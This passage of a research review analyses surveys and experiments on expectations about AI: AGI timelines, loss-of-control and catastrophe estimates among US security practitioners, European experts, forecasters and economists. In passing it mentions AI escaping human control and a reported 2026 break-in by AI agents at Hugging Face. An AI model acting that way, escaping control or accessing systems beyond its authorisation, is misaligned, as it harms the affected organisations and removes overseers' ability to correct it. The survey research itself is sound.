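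Officials also answered questions about 17 specific effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, from local jobs to the likelihood of a great-power war. In the main analysis, none of these answers changed significantly between the two survey years. But officials had become much gloomier about the century overall, so they had probably become gloomier about some specific effects too. The main analysis may have missed this because each official saw only ten of the 17 questions, the researchers ran so many tests that they had to set a strict threshold for significance, and they counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. When they instead estimated what the undecided officials would have said, several answers shifted significantly towards pessimism, including those on the economy, democracy, misinformation and quality of life.

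### Similar expectations, different policies

Over the two years combined, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected it to increase misinformation and 62% expected it to increase innovation. Nearly half (48%) thought it would reduce the number of jobs in their community, while 17% thought it would add some. Asked about the size of the national economy, 38% expected AI to increase it, 24% expected AI to reduce it and 22% didn't know.

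These questions covered a much longer period than the three years that the central banks asked executives about, but none was about how capable AI would become. A county commissioner who expects fewer local jobs by 2050 may therefore be thinking of self-service tills or of machines that can do every job in the county.

Democrats and Republicans made similar predictions about AI's effects. Hatz and colleagues found a significant party difference on only two of the 17 effects, quality of life and physical health, with Republicans somewhat more pessimistic about both. Republicans were also significantly less supportive of 13 of the 15 policy measures, even though each official saw only five, which makes differences harder to detect. Two officials who both expect AI to destroy jobs in their town can therefore disagree about wage subsidies because they have different views of what governments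 should do. A local politician's party is probably a better predictor of their vote on an AI bill than their forecast is.

Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support, retraining for people at risk of losing their jobs had 76%, and rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair had 72%. But 58% opposed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that some propose as an answer to mass unemployment.

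Most officials (57%) thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. The possible answers jumped from 25% to 75%, so anyone who saw an even chance had to choose a higher or lower figure. About 30% said they would feel adequately informed to make such decisions, while 52% said they would not (the paper's main text gives 54%).

The rise in support for regulation therefore came from people who mostly expected someone else to regulate AI. Agreeing that the government should regulate AI commits a township supervisor to nothing, because the statement doesn't specify which government should act, which systems it should cover or how much it should spend. Hatz and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold for state or federal politicians.

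### National security practitioners on AGI and loss of control

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners about AGI, superintelligence and catastrophe, topics that most surveys of executives leave out. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. About 87% of respondents had served in the US government or still did, and half of those had at least ten years' service. Respondents included retired generals, former under-secretaries, senior diplomats and intelligence officials.

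The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and used "ASI-like" for artificial superintelligence. For each milestone, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of its arrival.

| Question | Typical answer | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI emerge? | 2032 (median) | 63% said by 2032, 80% by 2035 |
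| When will AGI give way to superintelligence? | 2038 (median) | Twenty people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | 33% (median) | The middle half ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050? | 1% to under 5% | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Under 1% | A majority chose this answer |

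In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median date for a 90% chance of AGI was 2040, according to a web summary. Even the late end of a typical respondent's range therefore falls within a mid-career official's working life. The researchers note that the 2032 date is close to professional forecasters' dates.

Seventeen of the 111 experienced practitioners, roughly one in seven, had trouble with this forecast format and gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90% date earlier than their 50% date. In these cases the researchers kept the middle date and dropped the other two.

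Twenty people, almost a fifth of the sample, said that superintelligence would never follow AGI. The other respondents tended to expect a fast transition, with a median gap of five years between the two milestones. If the 2038 figure is a median of only those who named a year, it is too early for the group as a whole.

Respondents disagreed most about loss of control. Their estimates of its likelihood clustered at the high and low ends, so 33% is a midpoint that few of them believed, not a consensus that defence planners could rely on. The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary mistakenly presents the 33% as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape human control. The summary also describes the scenario as one with no way to regain control, which would exclude an agent that only briefly escapes a test environment.

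Most respondents evidently did not equate loss of control with mass death. If an official gives a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years and a 4% chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people before 2050, she must believe that at most about one in eight losses of control would cause such a catastrophe. She may be imagining AI systems that nobody can properly correct running parts of the economy or the armed forces badly for years without causing any single disaster.

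Respondents were also divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident.

### The 61% figure

In the survey's best-known result, 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculated this figure by comparing each respondent's answers to two questions. One asked how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill more than ten million people before 2050. The other asked how high a probability of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Respondents answered both by choosing from ranges, such as 1% to under 5%.

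Only 56 people gave a usable answer to both questions. The percentages correspond to these numbers:

- 25 people (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit.
- 9 people (16%) chose the same range for both.
- 22 people (39%) put the risk below their limit.

The 61% combines the first two groups. But someone who chose "1% to under 5%" for both the risk and her limit might put the risk at 2% and her limit at 4%, and so find the risk acceptable. Twenty-five respondents clearly thought the risk too high, fewer than half of the 56 and under a quarter of the full sample. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in one passage that most respondents believe the risk right now already exceeds their threshold. The figures don't support "most", and the question was about the period up to 2050.

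The missing respondents can't be assigned to either side. Someone may refuse to set an acceptable probability of ten million deaths because they consider the danger remote or because they find the trade-off repugnant. Of those who answered the question about limits, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one.

Respondents' estimates of the risk could also exceed what they would accept either because their estimates were high or because their tolerance was low. About a third would accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and would accept almost none counts the same as someone who puts it at 33% and would accept 10%.

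Respondents' answers on policy showed less alarm than the headline. On the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards or strongly prioritised safety, and 29% leaned towards or strongly prioritised speed. In a sample of this size, the three-point lead for safety is about three people. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety. The executive summary gives the 61% figure twice but omits this near-even split. Respondents were more wary of AI systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which the leading developers are trying to build. Only 10% wanted these systems prioritised.

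Respondents who gave very different probabilities could still agree on what to prohibit. Some 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. Smaller majorities would forbid AI to start military action that could escalate between states (70%) or to kill without human authorisation (56%). This resembles the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, since a general who thinks current models are unreliable and one who fears superintelligence can both want humans to control nuclear weapons.

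Of those surveyed, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. But only 44% were confident in international coordination as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, the lowest share for any approach they rated. Testing and evaluation ranked highest.

### What respondents wrote

The survey also drew more than 1,000 written answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to identify themes, then checked those themes by reading the full text themselves. One question asked for the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. It assumed that a gap existed and gave respondents no way to say that their colleagues understood AI well, so the replies are critical.

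The most common complaint was that the national security community underestimates the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one person wrote. Another thought that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". Several described colleagues who were just starting conversations that specialists had held years before, and others said that plans did not yet account for AI agents. If respondents are right that most of their colleagues have yet to take AGI seriously, the survey's median date of 2032 cannot represent the view of the national security community at large.

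Many respondents worried about dependence on vendors. They wrote that few senior officials have the technical training to judge a model, so agencies rely on the companies that sell AI to explain what it can do. Some feared that companies would use this position to shape policy for profit, and one complained of "exorbitant prices". Respondents also said that government has no independent capacity to test AI systems before using them for military purposes. Officials in this position can't tell whether a company is exaggerating its model's usefulness or its danger.

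The errors ran in different directions. Several people thought that leaders overestimate what current models can do and underestimate how hard it is to fit them into military equipment. Others regarded made-up answers as an inherent flaw of language models and insisted that AI should only assist human experts. One respondent wanted to keep AI out of national security decisions altogether.

Respondents knew of no threshold or procedure for acting on signs of lost control, and some expected safety to lag behind rapid deployment whatever the signs. One expected warning signals but doubted that anyone was prepared for the larger event. A few worried less about a sudden failure than a gradual one, in which agencies hand over one task after another until nobody knows what they have given up or has the skills to take it back. In a separate question, 39% of respondents ranked this gradual surrender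 of human agency among the top three threats from AI.

Forty-two people, most of them cybersecurity experts, answered an optional part of the survey. When asked whether operators could detect, stop and correct an AI agent that went beyond its limits, nearly half (48%) said it would depend entirely on implementation, 26% had no confidence or thought it might be impossible, and nobody was highly confident. Most (92%) said existing agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own.

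A minority rejected AGI as a subject. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one person wrote. Another argued that the armed forces can improve their capabilities without taking a view on whether AGI is likely. Several saw the terms as marketing that companies redefine to attract investment. Even an official who expects AGI as early as 2032 could share these objections and think that a procurement rule or a testing standard is better without the term.

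### Who took part in the security survey

The Institute for Security and Technology recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and about a third of the recipients took part. Each participant received $150 for 30 to 50 minutes' work. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 55% named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues in effect surveyed AI specialists in national security, and a logistics officer or desk diplomat who rarely thinks about AI would have had little chance of being included.

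The researchers say that their convenience sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the sample size was designed to avoid too much bias in either direction, but increasing the size of a convenience sample doesn't remove selection bias.

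The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. The think tank says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the four researchers work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in measuring predictions. There is no sign that anyone altered the answers. But people who distrust the funder's campaign may have been less willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the survey, and nobody knows how the roughly 239 people who didn't take part would have answered.

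The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published in September and discuss their results alongside the incidents of July and August, so readers could easily mistake the answers for a reaction to those incidents. The disclosure may since have raised estimates of lost control, but only a second round could show by how much.

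Among respondents with government experience, 17% had served in Congress, a category that combines members, staff and support agencies. The survey is therefore no better evidence of national legislators' opinions than the survey of local officials.

### European experts and the Policy Delphi

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) consulted European policymakers and researchers using the Delphi method. In a conventional Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers send back a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and each expert can then revise their own. After a few rounds, the answers may converge on a consensus. Anonymity lets junior experts disagree with prominent ones more comfortably, and change their minds without losing face.

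A Policy Delphi uses the same procedure for questions that have no single correct answer. It is meant to set out the range of positions and the assumptions behind them, and participants don't have to reach agreement. They might rate how desirable and how likely a proposed law is, and explain both ratings.

The researchers, most of them at the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, invited 203 experts in April 2024, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 of them answered both. Most respondents were academics or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Five people from the European Commission and Parliament answered each round, but only two people from industry answered the first and one answered the second.

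Ojanen and colleagues departed from the usual Delphi method by not giving participants the first round's detailed results and a chance to revise their answers. They also let newcomers join for the second round, which asked mostly new questions about specific policies. They defend these choices by saying they wanted a wide range of views rather than agreement. However, the main attraction of a Delphi study is that participants reconsider their answers after seeing other people's arguments. Nobody did so here, which makes the study closer to two linked surveys of a small group.

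The first question was how large an impact AI would have on society over the next two decades. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how transformative the change would be and how serious the risks would be. The averages were similar, at 4.2 and 4.0, where 4 meant "significant" on both scales. But 36% of the experts (eight people) gave the top rating for change, "transformative", while only 18% (four people) gave the top rating for risk, "extreme". At least four experts therefore expected AI to transform society without expecting the risks to be extreme.

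Their comments help to explain the difference. Several were more concerned about harm to society in the near and medium term than about threats to human survival. When they picked up to three main risks to democratic societies, twelve of the 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation and related problems, and five chose the safety and security of advanced AI systems. The mention of democratic societies probably steered them towards political dangers, but their comments suggest that many would have chosen these anyway. An expert in Brussels who reports a "significant risk" may be thinking of three American companies' hold on computing power, while an American security official who gives the same answer may be thinking of AI that nobody controls.

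These experts expected great change but not strong government action. Four in five thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and nearly all the rest were neutral. While 86% considered robust global institutions for AI desirable by the end of the decade, just over a quarter considered them likely. About half favoured severe restrictions on larger and more capable models for safety reasons, and 46% thought such restrictions were unlikely within the next few years. Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap and attribute part of it to talk of an AI race, which makes policies that might slow Europe down look unrealistic even to people who want them.

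The lack of restrictions on large models is therefore weak evidence that European policymakers dismiss the larger scenarios. Some of the experts took those scenarios seriously but had concluded that governments would not act in time.

In the second round, experts rated what would keep European AI regulation from becoming obsolete. Two-thirds gave the highest rating to adequate resources for enforcement, at both the EU's AI Office and the national authorities. Only a third gave that rating to a technology-neutral definition of AI, the drafting technique the EU has relied on to make its rules last. One expert pointed out that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still called it rushed.

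Four in five also rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, such as voluntary codes of practice. Only one respondent in that round came from industry, so the result reflects the views of officials, academics and campaigners far more than those of companies.

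## Surveys that compare groups, time horizons and definitions

Two surveys about the arrival of AGI overlapped for nearly two weeks in the spring of 2026. National security practitioners gave a median date of 2032 in one, while AI experts gave 2050 in the other. The two groups were answering different questions, so the gap does not by itself show that security practitioners expect AGI sooner than AI experts do.

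### The LEAP panel

The 2050 date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each month, the institute questions computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and most of them placed in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Because the same people answer each time, the institute can see when individuals change their minds.

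The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers that panellists gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
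- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A system that outperforms 90% of lawyers and 90% of programmers, but only the average court interpreter, does not qualify. A system that its developer keeps for internal use does not qualify either, so the unreleased models that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly held in November 2026 could not count, regardless of their capabilities.

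Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. They then estimated the year, assuming that this happens. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. The institute's summary gives one date for all experts, without separating those in industry from those in policy.

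Questions about what a panel will think are easy to misread. In an earlier LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. An answer of 30% for "rapid" is a forecast of the share of panellists who will choose it, not the probability of rapid progress. Someone could be certain of that share and see no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised its report after critics pointed out the confusion. The AGI question avoids this because it asks for the probability of a majority.

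Panellists also rated how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach the level of electricity, a "technology of the century", and another 35% to the two levels above it, which the institute illustrates with agriculture and the rise of humans. Yet the median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039 (a quarter of 80%). The comparison is rough, because a few very high answers can raise an average without moving a median, but some of these experts seem to think that AI could change society more than electricity did, even before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

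Among the 264 people who answered both times, experts' average rating on this scale had risen from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

### Why the dates are eighteen years apart

The gap is larger than it looks because LEAP's 2050 date assumes that the panel will recognise AGI this century, and there is a one-in-five chance that it will not. With that chance included, the probability of AGI is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two questions. The security practitioners' date had no such condition, so the gap is about 25 years.

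The different definitions could account for the whole gap between the two groups' dates. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. They did not require that the system be on sale, be affordable or outperform nine in ten professionals. A practitioner who expected a costly model inside a laboratory in 2032 could therefore answer 2032, while a LEAP member who expected the same model that year would give a later date, because the model would still have to go on sale, get cheaper and master the last few occupations. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a change of wording moved the median date by nearly three times as much as this gap. No one will know how much of the gap is due to wording until someone asks the same people about both definitions.

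The choice of respondents probably matters less, though the evidence is indirect. Experts and superforecasters have quite different backgrounds, yet their dates were only three years apart when the wording was identical. Neither group resembles the security practitioners, who were a convenience sample. The practitioners might well have given a date earlier than 2050 on LEAP's wording too, but it would be surprising if the sample alone explained a 25-year difference.

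Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a model by the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI system, which sounds like a much lower bar than human-level ability in every domain. LEAP's superforecasters, who have some of the best forecasting records, gave 2047.

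LEAP's medians, which were 21 and 24 years ahead in 2026, also fit an old pattern. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they make the forecast, although the dataset was small. Dates can also change quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

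For planning, the early end of the range may matter more than the median. A ministry approving a power station with a forty-year life can't ignore a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, even if it trusts LEAP's experts more than the security practitioners.

### The public's dates

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). After reading a brief description of each term, 49% expected "expert-level AI" within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The institute describes the 49% as a majority, but it is just under half. The poll also found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever. The institute campaigns for much the same policy, so its choice of questions calls for the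 same caution as BCG's.

| Respondents | When asked | What they were dating | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| INSEAD alumni | Summer 2023 | Software with human-like intelligence and capabilities | 2028 to 2033 |
| American adults | Autumn 2025 | "Expert-level AI" | Shortly after autumn 2027 |
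| American security practitioners | April to July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

Business school alumni, the public and security practitioners gave earlier dates than AI researchers and forecasters. But the specialists answered strictly worded questions and the other groups answered loosely worded ones, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to expertise and how much to wording.

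Responses from LEAP's own public sample suggest that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. The sample's median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, against 2030 for experts. The 2037 date is hard to reconcile with half the public expecting expert-level AI by 2027. The difference may partly reflect LEAP's unusual sample, since many of its members had taken part in earlier forecasting research, but people may also think of different things when they read the two questions. "Expert-level AI" may bring to mind a chatbot that gives good medical advice, whereas a success rate on eight-hour tasks makes people think about what the chatbot still gets wrong.

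### Forecasts that have met results

Most of LEAP's long-range forecasts cannot be scored for years. One that can be checked sooner uses METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert takes. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

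On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast and covered more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected by December. It was also less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours, the level experts expected in 2030.

Mathematics may provide another test. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar award. In 2026 an Anthropic mathematician reportedly presented a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with a model's help. If mathematicians accept the proof, the forecast will have come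 true some thirteen years before its deadline. That would fit with METR's result, though one early success wouldn't prove that 60% was too low.

These experts may therefore be too cautious about what AI can do, whereas respondents to McKinsey's survey expected job cuts sooner than they came. Both errors can occur together if capable systems arrive early but organisations are slow to use them.

### The World Economic Forum's risk rankings

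The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is probably better known in boardrooms than any of these forecasts. It ranks 33 risks using the opinions of over 1,300 leaders and experts worldwide. The Forum published it on 14 January 2026, so the answers predate all of that year's incidents with AI agents.

The World Economic Forum ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" fifth for severity over ten years, but outside the top ten over two years. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) gives its two-year rank as 30th. The Forum confirms that no other risk climbs as far between the two horizons. Leaders who largely leave AI out of a two-year plan may therefore still consider it one of the most serious problems of the next decade.

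The same risk ranks eighth for 2026 alone, but that ranking counts how many respondents selected each risk, while the two-year and ten-year rankings are based on severity. About 50 people, or 4% of respondents, selected AI for 2026. A small group of very worried people can put a risk in eighth place this way even if most other respondents rate it as mild.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 AI experts. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 when the experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since all the experts chose top concerns but each rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

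A rank also doesn't measure probability. AI could rise from eighth to fifth because respondents became more worried about it or less worried about three other risks. They could rank it fifth because they see a 2% chance of an enormous disaster, or because they are nearly certain of widespread but bearable harm. The AI label is broad and could cover anything from biased claims software to loss of control. Misinformation and cyber insecurity, both of which AI can make worse, are ranked separately, at fourth and eighth over ten years. The headline rankings pool everyone's answers, so they don't show whether business leaders and government officials disagree.

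In a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The security practitioners gave much lower estimates, but for a catastrophe killing more than ten million people, so the two results don't conflict.

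### Economists' forecasts under different speeds of progress

An executive who expects little from AI may doubt that it will get much better or that the economy will respond quickly. The central banks' three-year forecasts can't distinguish between these doubts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking people to forecast the American economy, then to forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

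In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days, all as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and the researchers told participants that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

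The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Experts received $100 an hour for a survey that took about eight hours on average, and 3% of those invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and region.

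On average, economists gave a 39% chance to the slow scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 14% to the rapid one. They therefore gave a 61% chance to AI becoming far better than today's, yet their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5%, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the middle of the century. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

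| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49 | Growth if progress is rapid | Participation, 2050 | Participation if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

If the median economist were certain of rapid AI progress, their growth forecast would rise by about one percentage point. AI experts expected 1.8 points more growth than the median economist in the same scenario, so doubt about AI's capabilities explains only part of economists' caution. Economists also expected delays like those that followed electricity and the personal computer, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

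The effect on work looks larger. Under slow progress, economists expected labour force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050, mainly because the population is ageing. Under rapid progress, they expected it to fall to 55%, a difference of roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too. There was also a great deal of uncertainty around the median growth forecast. Under rapid progress, the typical economist saw an 80% chance that growth would be between 1% and 7%.

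Karger and colleagues also used a statistical breakdown to show that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how fast AI will improve. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters largely agree on the economics and differ over whether the capabilities will arrive. The finding is weaker for 2050 than for 2030 because the scenarios specify what AI can do only up to 2030. If two economists both assume rapid progress until then but disagree about AI progress over the following twenty years, their disagreement will look like one about economics.

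The slow scenario is also fairly ambitious. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argued that the slowest of LEAP's similar scenarios already described AGI or something close to it. This claim seems exaggerated for a system that fails at half of one-day programming jobs. But neither survey offered a scenario in which progress stops, so an economist who expected that had to put her probability on "slow".

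The groups made fairly similar forecasts but wanted different policies, as Democratic and Republican local officials had. Only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, and 37% supported universal basic income, compared with 48% of the public. Economists' favourite measure was retraining for workers displaced by AI, which 72% supported and which had also been popular with local officials. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists gave retraining a 10% chance of being adopted.

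## Experiments on what changes attention and opinion

The survey of local officials had no comparison group, so it could not show whether ChatGPT caused their growing pessimism. An experiment creates such a group. Suppose an organiser tosses a coin for each of 200 company directors and shows a demonstration of an AI agent only to those who get heads. The coin toss makes the two groups alike on average, even in unmeasured traits such as a fondness for gadgets. If the directors who saw the demonstration then expect AGI sooner, by more than chance would explain, the demonstration caused the difference. If the directors had chosen whether to attend, enthusiasts would have been more likely to come, and their existing views could have explained the difference.

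Political scientists run such experiments on working politicians. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes preparing briefings on 16 bills in a southern state legislature. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four randomly chosen bills. This let him compare the positions of legislators briefed on a bill with those of colleagues who were not.

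### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, used random assignment to study how politicians respond to messages about AI. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Each office received one of six messages, which combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing the issue. The content was one of the following:

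- a story, for example about growing competition between the US and China, or about the wrongful arrest of a man named Robert Williams after a facial recognition error
- expert information, with fact sheets
- background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control

The framing stressed either economic and technological competition or the ethical and social effects of AI. The researchers counted clicks on the links and both registrations and attendance for a December 2021 webinar on AI.

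Compared with the control message, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical framing attracted as much interest as the economic one in both parties.

These increases are relative to the control group's response rate. Neither the paper's abstract nor the researchers' later article for the London School of Economics gives that rate or a margin of error. Stories would have raised the response rate to about 4% if 3% of control offices responded, and to about 40% if 30% did. At the lower rate, with groups of equal size, the difference between stories and expert information would be about four responding offices.

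Schiff and Schiff (2024) call stories "at least as persuasive as expert information" in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. But they measured attention, and a click is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. An aide, rather than the legislator, may have opened the email. A legislator might register for a webinar because she already cares about AI or wants to hear the other side. People also click on a link before they have read what it leads to, and a fact sheet about AI may be a more tempting link than a think tank's home page.

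Experiments on other subjects suggest that attention and positions don't always change together. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in which three lobbyists gave policy expertise to randomly chosen legislators in two states. The lobbyists' expertise had no detectable effect on two public acts, co-sponsoring a bill and posting about it on social media, but the same kind of information did have an effect when it came from a legislative staffer. A think tank that emails strangers about AI may be more like the lobbyists than the staffer.

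Legislators engaged more with the Schiffs' emails in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions, and in states with little experience of AI policy. The researchers could not randomly assign these traits, so other differences between the states may explain the pattern. The agreement between the parties may not have lasted. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes how state AI policymaking looked bipartisan at first and later became more partisan. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, and the Schiffs' examples concern facial recognition and rivalry with China rather than AGI.

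### Headlines about extinction and present harms

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, not officials. The experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

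Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

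The table shows how reading about existential risks changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
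| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The warnings made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Only one result suggests that they also distracted people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). This result did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June coefficient and P value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely.

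In every group, participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Reading five alarming headlines evidently did not stop people from worrying about immediate harms such as deepfakes.

However, critics who complain of distraction are often thinking of money, research effort and legislative time. In the ratings in the table, a respondent could be very worried about both kinds of harm, but a committee with one free hearing date has to choose between them. A legislator could remain just as concerned about biased software and still give the date to superintelligence. The experiments don't show whether this happens.

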